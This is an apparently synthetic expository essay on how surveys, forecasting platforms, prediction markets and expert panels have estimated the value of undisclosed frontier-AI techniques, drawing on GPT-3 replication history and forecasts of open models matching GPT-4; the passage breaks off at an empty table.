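# Expert and crowd forecasts of how much frontier AI depends on undisclosed techniques

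## What is being estimated, and how judgments are collected

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A handful of companies build most of them, and outsiders learn only part of how. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded thirteen developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was just over 40, down from 58 a year earlier. New questions and new companies in the index may explain some of the fall, but most developers that appeared in both editions also scored lower. OpenAI dropped 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation and what happens to a model once people use it.

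How much of frontier models' performance depends on undisclosed techniques is a matter of judgment. These techniques are the training methods, data practices and engineering know-how that a developer uses but has not published. If they account for much of the performance, rivals without them will stay behind and a thief who copied them would gain a great deal, but if they account for little, whoever has the most computing power will lead. Researchers, forecasters and security specialists have offered views on this since the first large language models appeared, but hardly anyone has asked a panel directly for numerical estimates. Most of the evidence is instead about when a model that anyone can download will match the best model that is not available for download.

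### What a developer can keep to itself

Developers build a large language model in several stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Post-training turns this text predictor into a usable assistant by training it further on worked examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers. Engineers then have to run the finished model for many users at an affordable cost.

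Unpublished techniques could improve AI systems at every stage, from pretraining to deployment. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. Its pretraining examples include architectures that activate only part of the model at a time, better procedures for adjusting the weights, rules for dividing a computing budget between model size and data, and ways of cleaning text at scale. For post-training, it lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer further training. Its deployment examples include storing weights at lower numerical precision and having a small model draft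 text for a large one to check. Researchers have published all of these techniques, and outsiders can only guess at the current secrets by analogy with them.

The definition excludes model weights, raw datasets, computing power and common knowledge in machine learning. It counts a new method for filtering web pages as an insight, but not the filtered pages themselves, even though a rival trying to reproduce the model would lack both.

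Some secrets are also easier to keep than others. Some fit into a sentence and could leak in a conversation at a party, while others run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Products can also reveal secrets. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, competitors know that this is possible and can try to build one, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product.

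Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an insight stays valuable to its owner relative to everyone else. It may end because someone else discovers the same thing independently, or because the field supersedes the insight, which makes it worthless even though it is still secret. They write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. Between 2012 and 2023, the field advanced fast enough to halve the computation language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Forecasts about open models catching up are largely guesses about the shelf life of all of a company's secrets taken together.

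### Open weights and open recipes

A closed model runs only through its developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, though some of the methods used to train it can still be secret. A skilled reader can recover some of these methods from the weights, but not enough to repeat the training. That would take an open recipe, which is a published account of the data, code and training steps full enough for others to attempt the same model.

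Few prominent developers publish one. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Complete openness does exist, and Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Among the open-weight developers in their index, Wan and colleagues found two very different groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which have far more influence, averaged 30, and their scores imply that they disclosed somewhat less than Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI did. (The index also covers matters such as usage policies, so it is only a rough guide to secrecy about training.)

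When an open-weight model from DeepSeek matches a closed one, we learn that a second company could reach the same performance, but not that the method has become public, because DeepSeek may have used undisclosed techniques of its own.

### Months, multipliers and shares

The most common way to quantify this is the lag between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. Suppose a closed model released on 1 March is the first to score 70% on a mathematics test. An open-weight model scores 64% in April, and another scores 71% on 15 July. The lag at the 70% mark is four and a half months, from 1 March to 15 July. If no open-weight model had reached 70% by 1 December, we would know only that the lag was longer than nine months.

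Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that scale, the average gap between open and closed models was about four months in September 2026. Mozilla found a gap of 4.4 months using a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, with data from the nonprofit evaluator METR.

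A lag is hard to interpret, partly because it is measured between release dates. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that companies increasingly hold capable models back; when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it kept another model, with gold-medal skill in competition mathematics, for release months later. If the closed developer in the example had finished its model in mid-December but delayed its release, its true lead over a rival that released immediately would have been seven months.

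Secrets are only one cause of a lag, since an open-weight developer with fewer chips would trail even if every method were public. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can narrow the lag by giving a follower part of the benefit of a secret method without the follower learning the method.

A compute multiplier, the factor by which a technique cuts the computation needed for a given performance, measures the techniques more directly. With a multiplier of 3, a developer gets from 10 million chip-hours what others get from 30 million. Its effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) is then three times its actual computation.

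Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated multipliers for whole companies. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted an equation in which a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, depends on its training computation, its release period and its developer, with a remainder for whatever is peculiar to the model. They expressed the score y as log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). In these units a tenfold increase in computation added 0.79, and having DeepSeek as the developer, as opposed to some small company, added 0.28. The extra computation that would have bought the same 0.28 is

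M = 10^(0.28 / 0.79) ≈ 2.3

so DeepSeek performed as if it had 2.3 times the computation it really used. The same arithmetic gives Microsoft a multiplier of about 60, and gives 7.5 for the progress that the whole field shared over the period.

The estimate for OpenAI is roughly ten, but its standard error is nearly as large as the estimate itself (0.69 against 0.81 in log-odds), so the data cannot rule out that OpenAI had no advantage over a small developer. The uncertainty arises because calculating a model's training computation requires knowing its size and the amount of text it learned from, and closed developers seldom publish either. Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates for the large proprietary models. Their general pattern held when they dropped those models, but the method is still least informative about the companies that have the most to keep secret.

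Some people prefer to estimate a share of performance, but slightly different questions produce very different shares from the same data. Across all 809 models, computation accounted for 32% of the variation in scores and differences between companies for about 14%, though the company share rose to as much as 34% in narrower samples. At the frontier, computation explained 77% of the performance of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives performance at the frontier and that the effects of proprietary techniques appear mainly in small, efficient models.

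That is the most direct measurement available, but it doesn't isolate the effect of secrets. Good datasets and engineering skill raise a company's estimated effect even if nothing about them is secret. If a company discovered a trick halfway through the period, part of the trick's effect would be counted in the remainder for individual models. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which use extra computation on each answer and have since come to dominate the frontier. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them back, frontier progress looked less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

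One expert may estimate a lag of "six months" and another a multiplier of "a factor of three." Telling whether they agree requires converting the lag into a multiplier, which can only be done by assuming how fast everybody's efficiency is improving.

### Surveys, platforms and markets

In a survey, researchers put the same questions to many people, usually once. They can ask about anything, including quantities that nobody will ever observe. If they ask "what fraction of this model's performance comes from unpublished methods?", people will give numbers, but nobody can check them, and respondents lose nothing by guessing. Good respondents are also hard to find for questions about trade secrets. A large sample of academics will mostly give answers inferred from papers and products. Employees of the leading companies know more, but their contracts restrict what they may reveal, and even an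 anonymous answer may come from someone who benefits if the secrets seem valuable.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask for the probability of a definite event and score the answer afterwards. This requires resolution criteria, the written rules that decide a question's outcome. "Will an open model catch up by the end of the year?" is too vague to resolve. A workable version names the test, the required score, who must run the test and how many attempts count. It also defines "open". Mozilla's ranking of leading models, for example, has a separate label for weights that a developer has promised but not yet released, and forecasters could dispute the outcome if the criteria don't cover such a case. The drawback of precise criteria is that people end up forecasting whether the rules will be met, and an open-weight model can pass the named test while remaining well behind on everything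 else.

The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. For a question on whether an open-weight model will reach 70% by 30 June, three forecasts would fare as follows.

| Forecast probability | Score if the model makes it | Score if it does not |
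|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 can expect an average score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Reporting 0.9 instead raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse.

On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as one dollar, if an event happens by a deadline. A price of 20 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 20%. This is approximate because the price can differ from traders' average belief when their beliefs vary, as Manski showed in 2006, according to the literature review in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026). According to the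 same review, markets beat most moderately sophisticated benchmarks. Contracts that settle years ahead are less attractive because they tie up traders' money until then.

Headline accuracy figures for prediction markets need careful interpretation. Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices a month before resolution were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of cases. But according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), 74% of the yes/no markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026 ended in No, so always betting on No would have been right about three-quarters of the time. The paper also distinguishes whether an event will happen from when. In one of its examples, the contract for an event by 28 February traded at 0.20 while the contract for the same event by 31 December traded at 0.75, so traders expected the event, but probably after February.

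Questions about open models catching up inherently have this problem. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of a match by 30 June and the match arrives in mid-July, they get a very poor Brier score of 0.64 for misjudging the lag by two weeks.

In principle a market should also attract people who know something, since they can profit from it. *ForesightFlow* (2026) presents evidence that prices are well calibrated on average but do not fully reflect what insiders know. Insiders who trade now risk dismissal and prosecution. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Wired reporting cited in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. A data firm had flagged 77 suspicious positions, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Thirteen wallets opened within 40 hours of the unveiling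 of OpenAI's browser had together staked $309,486 on its launch date. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making $1.2 million on Polymarket from internal search data (Allyn 2026, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*).

All of these bets concerned launch dates or search rankings, which the public was going to learn anyway. Nobody can write a contract that pays out on the share of a model's performance due to secret methods, because no public event would settle it. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets can handle questions about lags, but little else on this subject.

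### Panels with rules

Scientists and regulators often use expert elicitation for questions that data cannot settle. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, define it as formal procedures for obtaining and combining expert judgments. They also note that the judgments are hard to check, because people resort to elicitation when other data do not exist.

The oldest of these procedures is the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to Dalkey and Helmer in 1963. Each expert gives an estimate privately. An organiser then circulates the group's answers without names, the experts revise their estimates, and the process may repeat. Anonymity keeps a senior figure from swaying the others. Critics object that the method produces artificial agreement, and *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* makes this objection to both Delphi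 and committees. Newer versions try to avoid this. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it, experts discuss their first estimates and then give second ones, without having to agree or change their answers.

Experts must give many estimates each, and the panels are small. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a convenience sample of nine cybersecurity experts. For each quantity, every expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. A single ransomware scenario required 50 such sets of answers from each expert.

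The Delphi method has an advantage when the subject is a trade secret, because employees of AI companies could give estimates anonymously. But much of the method's value comes from the reasons experts exchange between rounds, and these employees cannot share theirs. If an insider answered "twelve months" and everyone else answered "three", the others would have to ignore the outlier or follow it blindly.

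Roger Cooke's classical model deals with disagreement by testing the experts. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers calibration questions whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* (Colson, Megiddo and colleagues, 2019) used ten of these. For every question, an expert gives the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of what they think likely. These five values divide the range into six intervals, which should contain 5, 20, 25, 25, 20 and 5% of the true values. A statistical test compares these percentages with where the true values fell and gives an accuracy score between 0 and 1.

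Suppose the six intervals set by one expert's five values contain 0, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 0 of the ten true values, which is close to the ideal. That expert's accuracy score is about 0.82. A second expert gives ranges that are far too narrow, so three true values lie below all five of the expert's values, three lie above them, and one lies in each of the four intervals between. That expert's accuracy score is about 0.01. Narrow ranges raise a separate score for informativeness, and an expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff gets no weight.

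The testing is needed. Colson and Cooke report that in 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, and weighting experts by performance gave better results overall than weighting them equally.

One suitable calibration question for undisclosed techniques is how many months passed before an open-weight model matched a given closed model on a given test. But such questions would test how well an expert knows the public record, and someone who knows it well may still have no idea what goes on inside a company.

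Choosing the panel is harder still. Colson and colleagues excluded industry experts to avoid conflicts of interest, though they acknowledged that these experts had relevant knowledge. A panel on AI secrets that did the same would lose nearly everyone who has seen the methods in use, and even those people may have seen only some of them. At the third of RAND's five proposed security levels, staff sign a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a researcher on the data team who asks about the training recipe and receives only a sanitised summary. Very few people at such a company could judge the combined value of its secrets, and they would be among those least free to answer.

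## Before 2023: Early judgments on secrecy and the copying of GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version for fear of malicious use, as Blunt recounts in *Imitating Imitation*. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. By then graduate students at Brown University had trained their own copy on computing time that Google gave them. One of them told Toby Shevlane for *Artefacts of Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, that a high school student could do the same with enough money and the training code Nvidia had since published.

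OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently. Its May 2020 paper described the model's architecture and training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights of the 175-billion-parameter model private and offered access only through an online service. According to Shevlane, the reasoning was that bad actors would find the model itself hardest to recreate, because training was so expensive, and that the paper contained no truly novel insight. Some researchers who worried about AI risk thought the paper was the dangerous part, because it showed that a developer could get impressive abilities by spending far more computation on a far bigger model, which many people hadn't known. The essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most observers, Gwern included, were surprised that returns did not diminish at that size.

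Because of this worry, OpenAI delayed the paper by some months and avoided hype when writing it. Few people paid attention for the first seven weeks after publication. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak until 11 July 2020, then rose sharply when early users posted demonstrations of the model writing working code.

### Two years to a copy

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, examines what happened next. Cottier used public documents and consulted roughly 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience with large language models. The numbers are Cottier's own estimates rather than ones elicited from a panel, and most come with a range that Cottier was 90% confident contained the true value.

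Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every word, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Thirteen models announced by September 2022 qualified, including GPT-3. The nine detailed case studies covered seven of these models and two weaker ones.

DeepMind's Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3. DeepMind finished training it in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. The lag between publications was therefore about 18 months. Cottier guessed that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would make the lag between the end of each model's training 14 months.

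An openly shared equivalent of GPT-3 took 23 months to appear. In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication, to researchers who applied for access. Developers including the South Korean company Naver and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs had already built nine other GPT-3-like models, but they did not make the weights widely available. Most of them wanted to improve on GPT-3 or to serve another language, so the delay was partly because few people were trying to make an open copy.

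OPT-175B may not have been equivalent to GPT-3. Cottier accepted it because its accuracy was only about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks. Readers objected that people who used both models found OPT much worse. In January 2023, Cottier agreed that it was very likely significantly less capable, and said that he would probably not have counted it as a successful replication if he had begun the study then. The next candidate is GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced in August 2022. Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3, and using it instead would make the lag 26 months. Meta had the published method and plenty of chips and still fell short, which suggests that the GPT-3 paper left out something important, though Meta may also just have made mistakes.

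### Compute, talent and missing information

Cottier judged that computing power was the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. For an average project, computation cost about 16 times as much as salaries (90% range 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text (7 to 97). A lack of algorithmic insights was not a significant obstacle, because most insights became public. In every case study, the developer had published details of the architecture, training process and settings. Cottier's ranking therefore describes a period when companies kept few such details secret, and we can't use it to estimate how much a secret method would have held others back.

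EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3, but by February 2022 it had got only as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, a much weaker model. The cloud company CoreWeave let it use chips for free but could not supply enough. Sid Black, the main developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 if it had more chips. Cottier suspected that this was too high, but put the chance above 20%.

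Cottier also modelled how skill can substitute for money. With a budget B, a project can afford a final training run of

Q = (B / C) × U / (K × D)

operations. C is the list price of one operation at the chips' full theoretical speed, and U is the fraction of that speed the team achieves. K is the project's total computation, including experiments and failed runs, divided by the computation in the final run. D is the fraction of the list price that the team pays. GPT-3's final run took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $816,000 at 2022 list prices on perfectly used chips.

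A team with $1 million therefore needs U / (K × D) to be about 0.82. It can reach that by running its own chips at half their theoretical speed (U = 0.5, D = 0.3) and spending no more on experiments than on the final run (K = 2). Cottier thought only the top labs could do this. With $10 million, the required value falls to 0.08. Four people with two years of relevant experience between them could reach that with rented chips (U = 0.3, K = 5, D = 0.63).

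On these figures, the top lab gets almost nine times as much from each dollar. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about two, and know-how explains the remaining four or so. Cottier counted this know-how as talent, but it is also an undisclosed technique if a company has not published it. OpenAI, for example, did not release or explain the software it used to train GPT-3. Nvidia engineers and their collaborators had to work out how to spread such a model over thousands of chips, and they published their solution in April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta, AI21 Labs and EleutherAI all used Nvidia's code.

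### What publication was worth

Cottier estimated how much various disclosures had helped other developers, and how much the gaps had cost them.

| Information | Effect | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings (published) | Computing cost saved by anyone replicating it | 8% | 1–20% |
| GPT-3's training settings (published) | Time saved by EleutherAI | 1 month | 0–3 months |
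| Training code (unpublished) | Time lost by EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Training code (unpublished) | Time lost by Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them (unavailable) | Time lost by EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| GPT-3's existence and results (published) | Time saved by DeepMind and Google | 6 months | 1–18 months |

Some of these estimates have little evidence behind them. The 8% is based on two guesses about how much of a project's computation goes to finding good settings. One anonymous researcher at an AI company guessed perhaps 10%, and Cottier's own intuition was 35%. Cottier gave the researcher's guess three times the weight, which produced 16%, then halved the result because developers could have borrowed settings from similar models. Cottier also gives two figures for the time EleutherAI saved, one month in the summary and two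 weeks in the detailed chapter.

The six-month estimate matters most because it is how long OpenAI would have been the only lab with such a model if it had published nothing. Cottier first asked when the field would otherwise have expected a model of GPT-3's size. The average growth of training computation implied a date 25 months after the actual one, the upper edge of the trend implied 2 months, and a researcher's remark about other labs implied 12. With weights of 30, 50 and 20%, the average is 11 months. Cottier then cut this to six, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind, which had already begun building larger models, said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

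In RAND's terms, the GPT-3 insight had a shelf life of six months, with a range wide enough to include both a trivial lead and a large one. According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but did not know how useful very large language models were or how predictable the gains from scale were. A company can hardly sell such a model without revealing this. Code and settings are easier to hide, but Cottier estimated that having them would save a large company weeks and volunteers a month or two.

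In March 2022, DeepMind published a more valuable finding, a new set of rules for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text. Cottier calculated that these rules cut the computation needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. If DeepMind had kept them secret, it would have used compute about three times as efficiently as any rival that did not find them independently.

### What researchers credited for progress

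Surveys of the time asked much larger groups where progress came from, but not about secrets. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), largely a rerun of a 2016 survey, went to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17%), and each respondent saw only a random subset of the questions.

In five questions, AI Impacts asked people to imagine the past with less of some input and estimate how much less progress there would have been in AI capabilities. It called progress "an imprecise concept" and told respondents to use their own understanding of it. For algorithms, it asked them to imagine "half as much progress in AI algorithms" over the decade, perhaps with "conceptual insights being half as frequent".

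| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Half the effort on training datasets | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the researcher effort | 25% |

These are not shares of a whole. They add up to 220%, and they overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and hardware.

The question behind the 50% for algorithms removes insights from the whole world, whereas secrecy removes them only from competitors, so the figure does not measure the value of secret algorithms. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result a thousandfold in a decade, and that one company kept a further twofold improvement to itself. Without half of the field's progress, measured on a log scale, everyone would need about 32 times as much computation, while the company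 would need twice as much without its secret. A respondent could believe both things and still answer "50%". Most of the insights respondents had in mind were public, since researchers published nearly all the important methods of that decade.

The answer about researcher effort is a little more informative. If half as many researchers would have made three-quarters of the progress, then other groups would soon have discovered much of what any one group found. Secrets would then not last long, although respondents may not have considered this implication.

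In June and July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers, using a questionnaire it published as *Compute Survey 2022*. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) reported answers from more than 400 researchers in *The Main Resource Is the Human*, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues later counted more than 500 participants in *Resource Democratization*. According to CSET, more respondents named talent than computing power as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects they took up. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of computing power. But when researchers had to revise a project, over three-quarters cited problems with computing power, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's account of the survey.

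CSET also asked which of five factors (data, computing power, algorithms, the number of researchers or the level of support for AI projects) had contributed most to AI progress over the previous ten years, and which would contribute most over the next ten. Computing power got 59% for the past and 40% for the future, with much of the difference going to algorithms. Gilbert + Tobin reports CSET's caution that self-interest may influence such answers. People who develop algorithms have a reason to expect algorithms to matter more.

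Cottier ranked computing power ahead of talent, while CSET's respondents ranked talent ahead of computing power. But Cottier was considering models like GPT-3, and the CSET survey covered AI researchers more generally, most of whom never train such a model. Musser later urged commentators to consider the whole field rather than "a few important but anomalous language models". Frontier secrets matter for those few models in particular, so the survey gives little guidance on how much secrecy affects them.

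### How Cottier's forecasts turned out

Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading language model developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed about their results. This forecast came true within months. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method. In May, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2, although it had published the size of the first PaLM a year earlier. The 2025 transparency scores also support this forecast.

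Cottier gave a 65% chance that Google would openly release fewer of its best language models. This was also right, since Google has kept its leading Gemini models closed and released weights only for its smaller Gemma models. But it was easy to predict, because Google had not released its best models of early 2022 either.

Cottier also expected developers to produce models at GPT-3's level more and more easily. Under DeepMind's new rules, a model with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) should have matched GPT-3. In February 2023, Meta trained a similar model, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, on a trillion tokens and reported that it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. A published technique thus greatly helped Meta catch up with a model whose weights were closed. The frontier was not necessarily within reach, however, because greater efficiency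 lets more developers reach a given level of performance but also raises the level that the leaders can reach, as Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

Two of Cottier's forecasts are hard to score. Cottier expected about 20 more developers to build GPT-3-like models by August 2024, or about 100 if skill were no barrier. Checking this requires counting developers by how much computation they used for training, and many do not publish that figure. Cottier also expected the front-runners to stay more than two years ahead of other developers, but did not say which developers would belong to each group.

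Cottier gave a 70% chance that, over the five years to about the end of 2027, at least one developer would both want to spread advanced capabilities and be able to match the best language models within a year. This is the forecast closest to later arguments about open models. In September 2026, open-weight models lagged by an average of about four months, well within the one-year limit, though the limit was harder to meet in 2023 and 2024, when open developers were trying to match GPT-4. After the five years, Cottier thought it more than 50% likely that open releases of such models would decline substantially, either because the leaders had become too secretive and too far ahead to copy or because even willing developers had come to think open release too dangerous.

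## 2023: Forecasts that an open model would match GPT-4

Developers who wanted to copy GPT-3 could start from OpenAI's description of it, but OpenAI gave them almost no such information when it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023) pointed out the same day that the 98-page report on the model disclosed nothing about its training data. The report also omitted the architecture, size, hardware, training computation and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding these details, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main one.

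Anyone trying to match GPT-4 would therefore have to rediscover its methods, learn them from a leak or a former employee, or find other methods that worked as well. The arrival of an open equivalent would be a rough test of how much the secrecy mattered, and forecasters soon began writing questions about it.

### "No moat" or "totally hopeless"

The best-known argument that an open model would soon match GPT-4 came from a memo that a Google engineer circulated in April 2023. It claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an investor's word for a lasting advantage over competitors. Daniel (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy of the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and added that they disagreed with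 it.

"We have no secret sauce," Sernau wrote. His evidence was what hobbyists and academics had done since early March, when someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA. Many of them used LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights (about 16.8 million numbers), LoRA can build the correction from two 4,096 by 8 tables (65,536 numbers in total). Customising a model this way took hours and cost about $100. Berkeley researchers also spent about $100 training Koala, a small chatbot. In more than half of comparisons, people either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference.

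This evidence was weaker than it looked. Most of the projects started from LLaMA, which Meta had paid to pretrain, and some trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, a form of distillation. They showed that a follower can cheaply turn a good base model into a chatbot that resembles a better one in casual use. But none of the projects had built a base model as good as GPT-4's, and Sernau compared their models with ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

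Sernau also wrote that Google researchers regularly left for other companies, so Google should assume that those companies knew everything it knew. OpenAI in particular was hiring Google's senior people. If he was right, secrets spread quickly among companies that recruit from one another, but a volunteer group that can't match their salaries gains little until one of those companies publishes something.

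In July, Patel and Wong (2023) made a narrower claim in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They wrote that OpenAI was hiding GPT-4's architecture because it was "replicable", and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and at least five other companies to match the model in the near term. A training run cost tens of millions of dollars, which they considered trivial for such firms. They thought OpenAI's most durable advantages were its users, its engineers and its ability to stay ahead with later models.

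By then, some details of GPT-4's design had leaked. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised leaked details that put the model at about 1.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 16 "experts" of about 111 billion parameters each. The model used only two experts at a time.

OpenAI's leaders took the opposite view. Sutskever told The Verge, in an interview excerpted on downes.ca, that GPT-4 was "not easy to develop" and had taken nearly the whole company a very long time. In June, a former Google vice president asked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman whether an Indian startup could build a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us" but that they should try anyway, according to Zee News. In February 2025, he said he had been talking about cost, Storyboard18 reported.

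Sutskever and Altman both had a commercial reason to discourage rivals, but neither said that the obstacle was a secret. Sutskever pointed to the large amount of work involved and Altman to the large amount of money, and a company like Meta had plenty of staff and money.

In the short run the sceptics were right. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, 88 traders bet on whether any group, open or closed, would have a comparable model by October 2023. The last price was 2%, according to Accrue's *hyperion*, a listing of one user's markets. GPT-4 also held first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, until 26 March 2024, so even closed competitors needed a year to overtake it. In *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top of the chat.lmsys.org* (NMorrison, 2023), 46 forecasters had estimated that this would happen on 19 April,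 about three weeks later than it did.

### The Metaculus questions

The Metaculus question with the latest deadline, more than three years away, was *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4 before 2027?* (LLM stands for large language model.) It drew 63 forecasters and resolved Yes, with a final community forecast of 99%.

A stricter version, Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), opened on 28 September 2023. It asked whether a model as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 1 January 2025. It drew 108 forecasters and resolved Yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The final forecast was again 99%. Final forecasts like these provide little evidence of foresight, because by then people could tell what the answer would be or already knew it.

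On 10 October 2023, Metaculus users RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) posed a harder question, *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, asking about several years separately. Its target was moving rather than fixed, so an open model could match the original GPT-4 and still fail if closed models had improved in the meantime. In all, 126 people made forecasts.

| 1 January of | Forecast in about December 2024 | Forecast in mid-October 2025 | Result |
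|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | (already resolved) | (already resolved) | No |
| 2025 | 15% | (already resolved) | Yes |
| 2026 | 25% | 64% | Annulled |
| 2028 | 30% | not listed | not listed |

The December figures come from a copy of the question with 80 forecasters on Metaculus, and they appear to be the community's forecasts. In a separate contest, 18 Metaculus forecasters gave the same event a 20% chance, so the low number for 2025 was probably not a fluke.

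The 15% is odd because, with at most a few weeks to go, forecasters had seen almost every release that could matter, including Llama 3.1 405B, and still thought the answer would be No. Some may have missed a model released in the last days of the year. But I think much of the error must have come from misjudging how Metaculus would apply the word "frontier", which forecasters could do even if they knew exactly how good every model was.

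By mid-October 2025 the forecast for 2026 had risen to 64%, according to the sidebar of NMorrison's question. Metaculus then annulled the 2026 part, apparently on 21 October, ten weeks before the date it concerned. The reason is unclear. Nobody gains or loses points on an annulled question, so the 64% forecast counts as neither a success nor a failure.

### The Manifold markets

Manifold's users can write the rules for their own markets, and several created markets on nearly the same event. An undated snapshot, probably from around mid-2024, shows how much their prices differed. The snapshot comes from two copies of Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* than GPT-4, a market with only seven traders, and from the related markets listed beside it.

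| What an open model had to do | Price |
|---|---|
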